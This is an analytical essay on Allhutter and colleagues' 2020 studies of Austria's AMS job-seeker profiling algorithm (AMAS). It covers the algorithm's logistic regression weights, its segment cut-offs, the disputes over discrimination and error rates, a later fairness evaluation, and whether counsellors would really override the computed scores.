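# Doris Allhutter and co-authors' 2020 study of the Austrian AMS algorithm (AMAS)

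## How did the AMS algorithm sort job seekers, and how did the researchers study it?

In 2020 five researchers published two linked analyses of a statistical system that Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), had built to predict which job seekers would find work. The system is formally called the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenz-System (AMAS), roughly "labour market chances assistance system", but Austrians know it as the AMS algorithm. It sorts job seekers into high, medium and low segments according to their predicted chances, and the AMS planned to give each segment a different kind and amount of support. The AMS announced the system in October 2018 and began testing it in November.

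Doris Allhutter and Astrid Mager, both of the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, led the project. The other team members were Florian Cech and Fabian Fischer of TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, and Gabriel Grill of the University of Michigan. Their shorter publication, the Frontiers article, is Allhutter, Cech and colleagues' *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, published in Frontiers in Big Data on 21 February 2020 and funded by the Austrian Science Fund. The longer one, the ITA report, is a 120-page study in German from November 2020. The project behind it ran from August 2019 to October 2020, and its client, according to the ITA's *An algorithm for the unemployed*, was the Chamber of Labour, which represents Austria's employees. The Chamber therefore has a side in the matter, which bears more on the report's recommendations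 than on its description of the model, since that description comes from papers by the AMS and its contractor.

### What the researchers read

For the Frontiers article, the team collected newspaper stories, workshop slides, technical reports and policy papers from December 2017 to August 2019 and chose eight documents to read closely. Two come from Synthesis Forschung, the Viennese firm that developed the model: a concept paper on the method (October 2018) and a companion volume on the system's "social compatibility" (May 2019). Two more are AMS letters answering questions, one to the Ombud for Equal Treatment (April 2019) and one to the digital-rights group epicenter.works (August 2019). The other four are a Court of Auditors report, a minister's answers to a parliamentary inquiry, the same minister's labour market targets, and a report by the Ombudsman Board, a public oversight body.

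The researchers wanted to see how the people behind the algorithm framed, justified and shaped it while it was still being developed. They say they were not looking for a hidden truth about it. This focus limits what the article can establish. The team had no job seekers' records and could not rerun the model. They write that without more detailed data, it is impossible to know whether accuracy varied more between groups than the published figures suggest. They interviewed neither counsellors nor job seekers, because the AMS had not yet settled how counsellors would work with the system. There was also no routine use to observe, so anything the article says about effects on job seekers is a forecast. In his 2019 letter to the Ombud, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus*, AMS board chairman Herbert Buchinger wrote that the AMS had so far only analysed and categorised people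 and had "treated" nobody on the basis of the model.

The ITA report drew on more material. Cech (2023) writes in his dissertation, *Algorithmic Accountability*, that the joint project's material comprised more than 134 internal and public documents, and in his acknowledgements he thanks Allhutter and Mager for fighting the bureaucratic and political hurdles to access. The team also used comparative studies of similar systems abroad. Experts on an advisory board reviewed the report knowing who had written it, which is a weaker check than the blind review that Cech reports for the team's other publications. The evidence still consisted of documents about the system, though it now included internal ones. Legal proceedings also kept the system itself out of reach. Allhutter and Mager (2021) reported in *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit* that by early 2021 the data protection authority had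 stopped its introduction and the decision lay with Austria's Supreme Administrative Court.

One internal document is public. epicenter.works has put online a March 2020 slide deck, *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), that explains the model to AMS staff. It answers several questions that the Frontiers team had to leave open.

### From records to a probability

As far as outsiders know, the AMS gathered no new data for the model. It used its existing data warehouse, which combines social insurance records, mostly from employers who register their staff, with information job seekers give the AMS. Buchinger told the Ombud that the AMS checks some of this information against public registers or specialist medical reports. The law also lets the AMS collect data on how employers recruit and hire, but Allhutter and colleagues point out that the model used none of it.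 Apart from one regional variable, every input describes the job seeker.

The unit of analysis is the case (*Geschäftsfall*), a spell of registration with the AMS. There are about 1.2 million a year. Since the modellers needed cases whose outcome they already knew, they estimated the 2018 version on cases from 2015 and 2016. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, the concept paper, define two outcomes, or targets:

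- short-term: at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within 7 months;
- long-term: at least 180 days of unsubsidised work within 24 months.

Days of employment are added together, so several short jobs can count as much as one long one. The AMS (2019) told epicenter.works that part-time work also counts if the job carries full social insurance. By March 2020 the AMS had widened the definition to include presumed employment abroad. Synthesis attributed the choice of time spans to the AMS without explaining it, and the Ombudsman Board criticised the lack of explanation.

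The method is logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each characteristic carries a weight. The weights that apply to a person, plus a constant, add up to a score *s*, and the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

turns that score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of zero gives 50%, and positive scores give more. The estimation procedure, maximum likelihood, picks the weights under which the outcomes in the old cases would have been most probable. AMS papers use the term integration chance, or IC value, for the resulting probability.

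### The variables

Holl and colleagues print only one equation in full, which predicts the short-term target at the start of a case for people with a complete four-year record. The table lists each variable's categories and their weights in that equation. The first category in each row is the reference and has a weight of zero.

| Variable | Categories and short-term weights |
|---|---|
| Gender | male; female (−0.14) |
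| Age | up to 29; 30–49 (−0.13); 50 and over (−0.70) |
| Citizenship | Austria; other EU (+0.16); non-EU (−0.05) |
| Education | compulsory schooling at most; apprenticeship or intermediate vocational school (+0.28); upper secondary certificate or higher (+0.01) |
| Health impairment | no; yes (−0.67) |
| Care obligations, women only | no; yes (−0.15) |
| Occupational group | services; production (+0.17) |
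| Regional labour market | type 1, the best; type 2 (−0.34); type 3 (−0.18); type 4 (−0.83); type 5 (−0.82) |
| Employment in the past four years | at least 75% of days; less (−0.74) |
| Earlier AMS cases | none; in one of the four years (+0.65); in two (+1.19); in three or four (+1.98) |
| Earlier case of 180 days or more | no; yes (−0.80) |
| Most intensive AMS measure so far | none; supportive (−0.57); training (−0.21); subsidised employment (−0.43) |

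The table has 12 variables and 34 categories. Buchinger's letter gives 13 and 38. The AMS may have counted the four populations described below as another variable, which would explain the difference.

Allhutter and colleagues complained that the concept paper did not define health impairment. According to Marte-Huainigg, the model takes this variable from a yes-or-no field in the AMS's client software called *Begünstigung*, which in Austrian usage refers to officially recognised disability status. Taken literally, this definition is narrower than the label suggests, because a roofer with a badly damaged back but no such status would count as unimpaired.

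The AMS infers care obligations from insurance records. A birth notice or a claim for childcare allowance sets the marker for 15 years, and a child's co-insurance sets it for as long as the co-insurance lasts. Periods of leave to nurse or accompany a dying relative also count. A newborn is therefore treated the same as a fourteen-year-old. The marker applies only to women. The AMS told the Ombud that its regressions had found an effect of care on employment among unemployed women but not among unemployed men. Whether this justifies the restriction is part of the dispute over discrimination. The restriction also explains the number of combinations in the concept paper by Holl and colleagues. They multiply the numbers of categories (2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 50 × 5, where 50 is the number of possible career histories) and report 81,000. The product is actually 108,000, but it drops to 81,000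 when the care variable is removed for men.

The regional variable sorts local AMS offices into five types by comparing how many people enter unemployment with how many take up jobs. Each job seeker gets the type of their home district. In the 2019 version, the unemployment figure also includes people who are already unemployed, and the average ratio ranges from 0.41 in the best type, or more than two new jobs per unemployed person, to about 1 in the worst. The 2020 version added a correction for the business cycle, which the modellers calculated separately for each type. A man's home district could lower his score by 0.83, which is more than the deduction for being over 50 or having a health impairment, and about six times the deduction for being a woman.

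The split into production and services depends on the first digit of an occupation code. Allhutter and colleagues assumed that the codes follow the international ISCO classification, which would put managers under production and craft workers under services. That result is strange enough to suggest that the AMS numbers occupations differently, so criticism based on this assumption should carry less weight than the general criticism that two groups are very few for a whole labour market.

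Someone who registered with the AMS in three or four of the past four years gets almost two points more than someone who never did. This seems backwards, and Holl and colleagues give no reason for it. Seasonal work is probably part of the explanation. A waiter whom the same hotel lays off every autumn and rehires every winter has a case each year but also a job waiting. Long spells of unemployment lower the score again.

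Because all variables are categorical, everyone with the same combination of categories gets the same IC value. Marte-Huainigg reports that about 30,500 of the 81,000 combinations contained any real cases, and about 7,700 contained more than ten. Holl and colleagues add that the success rate observed in a combination can be used to improve the forecast, but they don't say how. The equation may therefore not be the last step in calculating the number a counsellor sees.

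### Ninety-six models and three segments

The published equation is one of 96. The AMS has separate models for each of the two targets, for four populations and for 12 points in the life of a case: the start, every three months up to the 24th month, and then months 30, 36 and 48. Time spent unemployed is therefore accounted for by switching models, which can change all the weights. According to the letter to the Ombud, women *gain* points in the models for long spells. Among people with a complete record, Holl and colleagues put 4% in the low segment at the start of a case, 45% after 12 months and 65% after 24.

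The first of the four populations consists of people whose social insurance status is fully recorded for the previous four years. The other three, which have only partial data, are young people, recent migrants and people with fragmented careers, such as parents returning to work. The AMS often used the label "migration background" for the migrants, and Allhutter and colleagues objected that no document defined it. But the concept paper indicates that they are people who came to Austria in the last few years and so have no earlier record there, and Marte-Huainigg's slides confirm this. Someone born in Austria to immigrant parents would go into the first population if they had a full work history. How the AMS assigned borderline cases remains unclear.

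The algorithm uses two cut-offs to sort job seekers into segments by their IC values. People above 66% on the short-term target are in the high segment, and people below 25% on the long-term target are in the low segment. Everyone else is in the medium segment. At the start of a case, roughly 64% of people with complete records were in the medium segment and 32% were in the high segment.

Accounts differ on where these numbers came from. The concept paper describes a standard procedure that picks the cut-off with the best combined rate of correctly predicted successes and correctly predicted failures. Buchinger told the Ombud that the AMS had set the cut-offs to reach a desired accuracy of about 80% and 85%, and to put doubtful cases in the medium segment. Allhutter and colleagues noticed the contradiction. The AMS's version is more believable, since optimising each model separately would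 hardly produce the same two cut-offs every time.

On top of the statistics the AMS laid a few rules of its own:

- Anyone under 18 goes into the medium segment, because Austrian law requires education or training up to that age.
- Anyone from 18 to under 25 whom the model would place in the low segment goes into the medium one, because of a legal training guarantee.
- Anyone over 18 with a firm job offer goes into the high segment.

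The system recalculates a job seeker's segment every month, and a counsellor may replace the computed segment with another. During a training course, the segment stays as it was when the course began.

Under the plan, job seekers in the high segment would get limited support and no lengthy courses. Those in the medium segment would get closer counselling and most of the funding. Those in the low segment would get counselling from an outside service, with expensive training or job schemes only where success looked likely. Certain groups, including disabled people and people over 50, would keep their special funding whatever their segment.

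### A worked example

The reference person in the published equation is an Austrian man under 30 with compulsory schooling, no care obligations and no health impairment. He works in services, lives in a region of the best type, and has held a job for at least three quarters of the past four years without ever registering as unemployed. All his weights are zero, which leaves the constant:

s = 0.10, so p = 52%

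He is in the medium segment. (Buchinger's letter gives 54% for the same group, without explaining the difference.)

Now suppose he had one earlier spell of unemployment, shorter than 180 days and without any AMS course. That adds 0.65:

s = 0.10 + 0.65 = 0.75, so p = 68%

This is above 66%, and he moves to the high segment. A woman with exactly the same record loses 0.14:

s = 0.75 − 0.14 = 0.61, so p = 65%

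She stays in the medium segment, assuming her long-term value is above 25%, which seems safe. Her score is three percentage points lower than his, and in this case the lower score brings more support, because she remains eligible for the longer courses that he would lose.

A real case in Marte-Huainigg's slides allows a rough check on the equation. A 42-year-old Austrian electrical technician in Salzburg, with higher education, had been unemployed for between nine and twelve months. He lived in a region of the best type, but over the previous four years he had worked less than 75% of the time, registered in one year, had one long spell and taken one training course. The published weights add up to −0.95, which corresponds to 28%. The system gave him 25%, using the model for his ninth month and a later year's data. The close match offers limited reassurance. His long-term value was 36%, so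 he was placed in the medium group.

A deduction has the opposite effect at the other cut-off, where someone just above 25% on the long-term target who loses a few points drops out of the medium segment and loses access to much of its training. Nobody can recalculate the long-term model from the concept paper, because Holl and colleagues print no equation for it. When epicenter.works asked for the full set of weights, the AMS replied that documenting the other models in the same way would cost around €4,500, and did not supply them. Developing the model had cost €237,142.80 before tax. The published weights therefore don't show how much being a woman, over 50 or a non-EU citizen counts towards the low segment. In *Algorithmic Welfare*, a lecture on the project, Allhutter (2021) presents the scenario of Schifteh A., a woman with non-EU citizenship and at least an upper secondary certificate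 who lives in a region of the weakest type. Her IC value is 22% and her segment is low. She belongs to the group of recent migrants, for whom the concept paper has no equation for either target.

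## Did the study show that the system discriminated?

Calling AMAS discriminatory could mean that the model used protected traits such as sex and age, that it gave some groups worse scores or was wrong about them more often, or that people would unlawfully lose support because of those traits. The AMS papers show that the model used protected traits and that groups got different scores. They contain too little information on error rates to judge whether the model was wrong about some groups more often. They could not show unlawful loss of support, because the AMS had not yet given or refused anyone a course because of their segment.

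There was little dispute about the inputs. AMS chairman Herbert Buchinger listed gender, age, care obligations and health impairment as traits that might matter under equal treatment or disability law. He excluded citizenship, arguing that the law protects ethnic origin and that three groups as broad as Austria, the EU and everywhere else do not reveal it even indirectly. That claim is too strong, since a broad category can still correlate with ethnicity. In the Frontiers article, the researchers made the same objection to the separate population labelled "migration background".

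In ITA's *When algorithms divide people* (2019), Doris Allhutter criticized the model for predicting worse chances for women, older people and people with disabilities. The AMS agreed that the model often did this, but disagreed with her about what it implied.

### Three kinds of bias

In her January 2021 lecture, Allhutter sorted the system's problems using a scheme that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published in 1996. Pre-existing bias comes from society, technical bias from the way people build a system, and emergent bias from using it as the world changes.

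Pre-existing bias is the best documented of these in AMAS. Groups that employers have long disadvantaged have worse employment records, and the model learns from those records, so members of these groups get lower IC values. Allhutter et al. reported that, at the start of unemployment, women fell into the low segment about twice as often as men, and people with incomplete records almost twice as often as people with complete ones.

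Her slides give these ratios without the underlying shares. Only 4% of people with complete records began a case in the low segment, so a ratio of two would mean roughly 5% of women and 3% of men, if there were equal numbers of each. That is a real difference, but few women would have started in the low segment. The ratio also doesn't isolate the effect of the gender variable, because care obligations and different work histories may have contributed to it. Separating these effects would require the unpublished long-term weights.

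Other groups also fared worse. Allhutter and Mager report that women with a "migration background" were placed in the low segment far more often than men, though they give no figure. Buchinger told the Ombud that older job seekers were over-represented in that segment, and that much the same was true of people with asylum or subsidiary protection.

A system can also disadvantage a group through a proxy, a variable that correlates with membership in that group. The researchers give the regional labour market as an example. If an ethnic minority is concentrated in districts with few jobs, a deduction for the district is partly a deduction for belonging to the minority. The worry is reasonable, but they offer no data on who lives in each type of region. They also point out that Vienna's districts differ greatly in population, while their residents look for work across the whole city. A job seeker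 there could lose points for an address that hardly limits their search.

Technical bias comes from the modellers' simplifications. The model records health in a single yes-or-no field, so it treats every impairment as equally harmful in every job. Its top education category covers everything from an upper secondary certificate to a university degree, which is one reason Allhutter thinks it badly underestimated Schifteh A., the woman in her scenario. Sharp category boundaries also make scores change abruptly. In the published short-term equation, the age deduction rises from 0.13 to 0.70 when a person turns 50, which would lower a 50% chance to 36% overnight.

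The separate models for people with partial data are harder to assess. The AMS needed some way to handle missing records, and the researchers accepted in the Frontiers article that separate models may improve overall accuracy. But they objected that nobody had explained why the AMS split these people into three populations, and they suspected that error rates were higher for them. The published figures don't settle whether this suspicion was right. Precision for the low segment ranged from 81% to 86% across the three provinces listed and differed slightly between men and women. The AMS had published nothing on recent migrants at the start of a case.

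Emergent bias appears after the modellers have fitted the equations. Allhutter's examples include the 2008 recession, Covid-19, the bankruptcy of a large local employer, and changes in law or policy such as Aktion 20,000, a scheme of subsidised jobs for older long-term unemployed people. The long-term target makes the problem worse. The AMS updated the model every year, but it had to wait 24 months to learn whether a case succeeded, so the newest outcomes came from people who had registered at least two years earlier. Austria also recognised a third gender in 2018, and the model had only two. The other examples show a model going out of date. They would amount to discrimination only if the change harmed one group more than another, and Allhutter gives no figures on that.

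### Do disadvantages simply add up?

The published equation deducts the same amount for being a woman whether she is 25 or 55, Austrian or not. The researchers thought this misrepresents how discrimination works. They drew on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's 1989 theory of intersectionality, according to which overlapping disadvantages can have an effect different from the sum of their separate effects. An employer may treat a woman of Turkish descent in a way that neither Turkish men nor Austrian women experience, and two separate deductions may not capture that treatment.

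The reference man has a score of 0.10, or a probability of 52%. A non-EU woman over 50 who is otherwise like him loses 0.14 for gender, 0.70 for age and 0.05 for citizenship, which gives her a score of −0.79, or 31%. A model with interaction terms would have an extra weight for the combination, which could raise or lower her score. The objection therefore doesn't establish whether AMAS was too harsh on such women or too generous.

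The researchers' example, a 51-year-old woman with a "migration background", fits the system less well than they assumed. The effect of being a woman could differ for recent migrants, who had their own equations, and it could also differ by length of unemployment. The care variable is also an interaction, since it counts only for women. However, the objection still applies within each equation.

Buchinger had answered a related question by saying that the AMS monitored outcomes in 29,000 combinations of characteristics and adjusted the weights where necessary, so combined effects entered the model only to the extent that they occurred in reality. He gave the example of older people, whose chances fall markedly again if they also have health problems. But that happens in a purely additive model too, because it adds the deduction for health problems to the one for age.

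His reply would be stronger if the AMS based a person's IC value partly on the success rate observed among people with the same combination of characteristics, as the concept paper hints. That rate reflects every interaction between the characteristics. But most combinations are rare. By Marte-Huainigg's count, about three quarters of those that occurred had ten cases or fewer, and with ten cases, one person's outcome changes the rate by ten percentage points. Allhutter lists comparisons with few observations among the technical biases, and says that minorities suffer most from unequal error rates. So the AMS could either ignore interactions or estimate many of them badly. Statistical methods exist that compromise between the two, but the AMS didn't say whether it used any.

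### The AMS defence

The best-known argument for the system is that its scores describe the "harsh reality" of the labour market. When AMS board member Johannes Kopf announced AMAS, he said that it took this reality into account but that "logically it cannot discriminate itself" (quoted by the Institute of Technology Assessment). Buchinger made the same case more carefully. Women got a deduction in most constellations because women in those constellations had found less work. In long spells of unemployment they had found more, so they got a bonus. Choosing a young Austrian man as the reference person changed nobody's result, because with an older reference person youth would have appeared as a bonus.

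That last point is correct, and it refutes the complaint that the model treats men as the norm. To the other points, the researchers replied that the weights reflect employers' hiring and the wider economy, while the system presents the result as a property of the job seeker. They added that an average for all women is wrong for many of them, since employers in some sectors prefer women. Neither reply shows that the forecasts were wrong on average. Their better argument is about how the AMS planned to use the forecasts. An accurate forecast can still be an unfair basis for distributing help. If the AMS had planned to give more training to people with low scores, the same deductions would have favoured the people whose scores they lowered.

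In a list of further answers to the charge of discrimination, Marte-Huainigg told AMS staff that the system reveals disadvantage but does not cause it, and that the computer makes no decisions. The researchers answered that withholding training because of a forecast can help make the forecast come true, and that counsellors short of time might simply follow the computer.

She also wrote that women were mainly in the medium segment, where most of the funding was to go. Buchinger had said that they were over-represented there and under-represented in the low segment and especially the high one. His account and Allhutter's figure can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Allhutter counted women at the start of unemployment, while Buchinger was describing women who were unemployed at the time, many of them well into a spell. He attributed their small share of the low segment to the bonus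 for long spells. His figures are reasonable evidence against the claim that AMAS would push women as a group out of training, but they don't help a woman whom the system puts in the low segment on her first day of unemployment.

Marte-Huainigg said women received 3.5 percentage points more of the budget, but did not say what this was compared with. It was probably their share of the unemployed. Allhutter and her co-authors replied in the Frontiers article that the policy of equal funding for men and women, which the AMS had cited as a protection, had recently ended. They cited a 2019 paper by Paola Lopez. Buchinger's letter describes a smaller change. Women would still get more than a proportionate share, but no longer necessarily 50%, because the minister had changed her instructions. This replaced a fixed guarantee with a preference that a later minister could weaken again.

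The strongest part of the defence is the promise to fund protected target groups whatever their score. The AMS could spend part of the budget only on older, disabled and long-term unemployed people. In her lecture, Allhutter mentions the promise without disputing it. If the AMS had kept to it, the deductions for age and disability would have harmed people much less than critics feared. But in April 2019 Buchinger wrote that the AMS was still discussing whether to use the scores to choose *within* the target groups. If it had done so, a 58-year-old could have lost a place to another 58-year-old with a higher score. Refugees had no such protection, because the minister did not count them among the groups to receive special support.

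Buchinger conceded at the end that indirect unequal treatment on protected grounds was possible in the funding of courses and jobs, because lower chances might rule out some offers. He thought the special programmes kept this risk small and that the law would permit any unequal treatment that remained. The AMS is legally required to promote equal opportunity and to use its money effectively, and he saw AMAS as a way to reconcile these duties.

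Documents about a model can't settle whether the system was lawful. That depends on who was refused what, how comparable people fared, and whether the AMS had a good enough reason for any difference in treatment. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, called the system "very likely illegal" under anti-discrimination law. Allhutter and Mager wrote more cautiously that systematic unequal treatment exists *if* certain groups land in the low segment more often and therefore cannot get training. The data protection authority prohibited AMAS in 2020 without finding discrimination. It objected that the AMS lacked a legal basis for profiling, as Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) recount in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*.

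### A test on young job seekers in Vienna

Achterhold and colleagues were also the first to evaluate the AMAS model on individual records. Their data came from a survey of people who registered with the AMS in Vienna between April and September 2014, linked to administrative employment records. They used the 678 respondents under 25. They rebuilt the short-term model from the weights the AMS had published for young adults, applied it without refitting, and compared its predictions with what happened. The main results come from the about 200 people, 30% of the sample, whom they had set aside for testing.

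They measured fairness in two ways. Statistical parity requires that equal shares of women and men land in the high segment, regardless of outcome. The other standard, which they call separation, compares people with the same outcome. Among those who failed to find enough work, for instance, the share wrongly placed in the high segment should be the same for women and men. The table gives the gaps, and a positive number means a larger share of women. The last column shows the gaps after a correction that adjusts the predictions separately for each sex.

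| Women compared with men | Actual outcomes | AMAS | AMAS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share re-employed, or predicted to be (difference) | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| The same shares as a rescaled ratio (0 = equal) | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Share in the high segment among those who found work (difference) | – | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Share in the high segment among those who did not (difference) | – | 0.19 | 0.04 |

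Young women in the test group found work more often than young men, and the model overstated the difference. The two figures for predicted re-employment imply that the model put about 21% of the women and under 2% of the men in the high segment. The women's scores were therefore too favourable, the opposite of the bias discussed in the public debate, and a favourable score meant less support.

Reporting these numbers to two decimal places makes them look more reliable than they are. They imply that about 20 of the 200 people in the test group were in the high segment. Nearly all of those 20 were women, and half did not reach the target. If a few people had had different outcomes, the error gaps would have changed considerably.

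The weights show how such a large gap can arise. For young adults, being a woman *adds* 0.20, while care obligations subtract 1.05. A 22-year-old man with vocational schooling, a service occupation, no health impairment and no AMS record, who lives in a region of type 4, has a score of 0.60, or 65%, at the start of his case. This is just short of the 66% cut-off. A childless woman with the same record has 0.80, or 69%, and goes into the high segment. With a child, she would have 44%. Because the categories are coarse, many people share the same score, and a small weight can move a whole group across the cut-off.

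(The paper describes these weights as base-10 logarithms of odds ratios, whereas logistic regression needs natural logarithms. This is probably a slip in the description. Taken literally, it would mean that vocational schooling multiplies the odds of finding work by more than 12, while natural logarithms give a believable 3.)

This only partly refutes the AMS's claim that its scores mirror reality. Any cut-off well above the average chance of finding work can magnify a modest difference between groups, even if every individual probability is right. A direct test would compare how often women and men with the same score, say 60%, find work, and Achterhold and colleagues don't report one. They do show that the sorting, which would have determined support, was more unequal than the outcomes.

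They found ways to reduce the gaps. The correction in the table almost closed them, while accuracy fell from 67% to 64%, a loss they consider acceptable. But the share of correct predictions in the high segment fell from 50% to 38%, which is a bad trade-off for the job seekers wrongly placed there. A logistic regression trained on the survey data under a fairness constraint did better. It eliminated the gap in wrongful high placements with an accuracy of 66%, compared with 69% without the constraint.

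Critics of AMAS often wanted the protected variables removed. Achterhold and colleagues did not test what effect this would have. Their corrections all require knowing each person's sex at some stage, so an agency using them would have to keep that information. Deleting the gender variable would not have removed sex from the model, because the care variable also depends on it. The researchers left citizenship to future work, and their list of weights for young adults does not include it.

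The findings apply only partly to older job seekers. The short-term weight for women is positive in the young adults' model and negative in the one for people with complete records, so the direction of the bias may well reverse with age. The sample covers one city in one year, and the researchers had to replace the AMS's data on health and care with survey answers. Some of the young people had also received support in the meantime, which may have changed their outcomes. It is also uncertain whether a place in the high segment would have disadvantaged the young women. In 2019 Buchinger wrote that the AMS assigned all young adults to the medium segment, whereas the 2020 rule moved only those who would otherwise have been in the low one. Since nobody under 25 could be in the low segment, the study did not test the long-term model. Allhutter's figure of twice as many women as men in the low segment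 concerns a part of the system that no outsider has been able to check against job seekers' records.

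## Could errors be seen and corrected?

The AMS usually put the accuracy of AMAS at 80 to 85%. These figures are for precision, the share of people in a segment for whom the prediction proved right. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* reports that precision in the concept paper ranged from 80 to 84% for the high segment and from 81 to 91% for the low one, depending on the group and the length of the case. AMS chairman Herbert Buchinger told the Ombud that no more than 15 in 100 people placed in the low segment at the start of a case would reach the long-term target. This slightly understates the error, since a precision of 81% means that 19 in 100 would reach it.

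### What the accuracy figures measure

Precision depends heavily on the cut-offs, which the AMS chose to reach a desired precision. Everyone in the high segment has a forecast of at least 66%, so if the forecasts are right on average, well over 66% of the group will succeed. Most wrong results are therefore expected even when the algorithm works properly. If 100 people each have a 22% chance of finding enough work, about 22 of them will find it, and the AMS will have wrongly put those 22 in the low segment.

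The average also doesn't show how doubtful the cases near the cut-offs are. One in three people with a short-term score of 67% will miss the short-term target, and almost one in four people with a long-term score of 24% will reach the long-term target.

In her 2021 lecture, Allhutter gave a wider range of 69 to 94% for "other segments" and put the number of people with wrong results at about 120,000. She almost certainly didn't mean the medium segment, for which the AMS makes no prediction, so the range probably covers further populations and later points in a case. Her slides don't give the period or the total behind the 120,000. At the start of a case, about 36% of people with complete records were in the high or low segment. If that share held for all 1.2 million cases a year, there would be about 430,000 predictions, and an error rate of 15 to 20% would make 65,000 to 86,000 of them wrong.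 Her figure must therefore include other errors, such as those in predictions made later in a case. It also doesn't measure how many people would have lost a course because of an error.

Precision is the share of people placed in a segment who belong there, so it doesn't count those wrongly left out. The researchers illustrated this with 100 people, of whom 30 belong in the high segment. One model places 30 people in that segment and is right about 24 of them, while a stricter one places 10 and is right about 8. Both have a precision of 80%, but the first misses 6 of the people who belong in the segment and the second misses 22.

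| | Model picks 30 | Model picks 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly picked | 24 | 8 |
| Wrongly picked | 6 | 2 |
| Overlooked | 6 | 22 |
| Rightly left out | 64 | 68 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy (all correct results) | 88% | 76% |

The Ombud asked how the errors of AMAS split into false positives and false negatives. Buchinger answered that the distinction made no sense here, because the only possible errors are people in the high segment who unexpectedly fail and people in the low segment who unexpectedly succeed. The medium segment contains everyone else and involves no prediction that could be wrong.

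This is consistent, but it leaves out people who were wrongly excluded from a segment. A carpenter who would have found a job within weeks but is placed in the medium segment doesn't count as an error, even if the AMS pays for a course he doesn't need. Still, the AMS had a reason to care about precision, because precision for the low segment measures the error most likely to hurt job seekers, which is being wrongly placed in that segment.

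Whether 80% is good depends on how well counsellors would do on their own, which Buchinger called the real test. He was sure that the algorithm and the counsellor together gave the best results. In a pilot, counsellors had agreed with the algorithm in three out of four cases and had tended to be slightly more pessimistic. But he didn't say whether the counsellors or the algorithm turned out to be right when they disagreed.

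In the only outside test, Achterhold and colleagues' study of young people in Vienna, precision for the high segment was only 50%. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop from 80% to 50%, even in a group of about 20, but the study used survey answers in place of some AMS data, which may have made the model look worse.

Introducing AMAS would have made its errors harder to measure. The AMS compared forecasts with outcomes every year. If people in the low segment had found less work because they received less training, precision would have risen, while successful help from the AMS would have lowered it. The Ombudsman Board said of the existing figures that, if the forecasts of poor prospects were correct, the AMS's support had not improved those people's chances. To tell an accurate forecast from a self-fulfilling one, the AMS would have had to keep giving full support to some people with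 low scores.

### Gaps in the documentation

The AMS published a good deal about the system. Its concept paper sets out the method, the variables, one full equation and precision figures for nine groups, and the AMS also answered long lists of questions from the Ombud and epicenter.works. The Ombudsman Board praised its efforts to be transparent. The researchers were more critical, because the concept paper explains the logistic formula at length but leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check the system.

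The AMS did not publish precision figures for most of the 96 models, or the long-term weights, which determine who goes into the low segment. It also left out several definitions that it had. Marte-Huainigg explained health impairment, care obligations and the population of recent migrants in only a few lines of her training slides.

Some errors would have been hard for even the AMS to spot, because about 22,800 of the combinations of characteristics that occurred had ten or fewer cases. If the model gave each of the ten people in one combination an 80% chance of finding work, six or fewer would find it about one time in eight, even if the forecast was right. So if only six found work, the AMS couldn't tell from that result whether the forecast was wrong.

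This problem is easy to overstate, because the weights come from all cases together and a forecast for a rare combination doesn't rest on ten people alone. Even if each of the 22,800 rare combinations had ten cases, they would also make up only 228,000 cases, under a fifth of the 1.2 million a year, assuming both counts cover the same cases.

Counsellors could see more than the public. Their screens showed a client's two percentages, the computed segment and, if the client's records were complete, a short text listing characteristics that stood out. About 30% of clients had incomplete records and therefore no text. The AMS had also published little about errors for these clients.

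The text was a doubtful explanation of the classification. According to the AMS's *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, a December 2019 guide to answering clients' questions, counsellors could name the two criteria that had most affected the result. Three months later, Marte-Huainigg told staff that the characteristics in the text stood out but were not the cause of the classification. Counsellors might therefore have given the wrong reason to a client who asked why her chances were low.

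Nobody outside the AMS had audited the system either. When epicenter.works asked about an audit, the AMS (2019) replied that it knew of no recognised audit procedure for algorithms. The social ministry promised in a leaflet, *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), that a recognised research institute would observe the system's introduction from 2019 and report regularly, so that problems could be fixed quickly. In March 2020 the AMS was still preparing this research.

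### The counsellor as a safeguard

The AMS responded to worries about errors mainly by saying that counsellors would make the final decision. Its contractor Synthesis called the score a "second opinion", and the AMS adopted the phrase. A counsellor could replace the computed segment with another and give reasons, unless a fixed rule applied, such as the one for people under 18. Good reasons included a client's motivation, a qualification missing from the records, or a change in childcare or health. The AMS also told counsellors to assure clients that the counsellor's judgement always counted for more than the computed result.

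Moving someone *down* to the low segment was harder. Counsellors in the pilot had given lower estimates of people's chances than the model, so the AMS planned to require a *Perspektivencheck* first. This was a standardised set of tests and interviews, and its result could overrule the counsellor. The AMS also planned to offer the check to people whose computed chances were low.

The researchers doubted that counsellors would often disagree with the computer in practice. Appointments were already short, and the AMS expected AMAS to save time. Counsellors would have to explain the score, discuss it with the client and justify any change, so accepting it would usually be quickest. Counsellors also had no way of knowing which forecasts were wrong, and a number calculated from more than a million cases can look more objective than a personal impression. Synthesis itself warned against letting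 the algorithm become the "first opinion".

The researchers' main precedent was a profiling system in Poland. Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues reported in 2015 that counsellors there hardly ever changed the computed result, and that they became more suspicious of job seekers who asked how the system had reached it. Their findings make the worry credible, but evidence from one foreign system can't show how Austrian counsellors would have behaved.

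In the AMS pilot, counsellors' assessments differed from the algorithm's in about a quarter of cases. If counsellors had changed only 1 or 2% of results in routine use, that would have been a strong sign that they were deferring to the algorithm.

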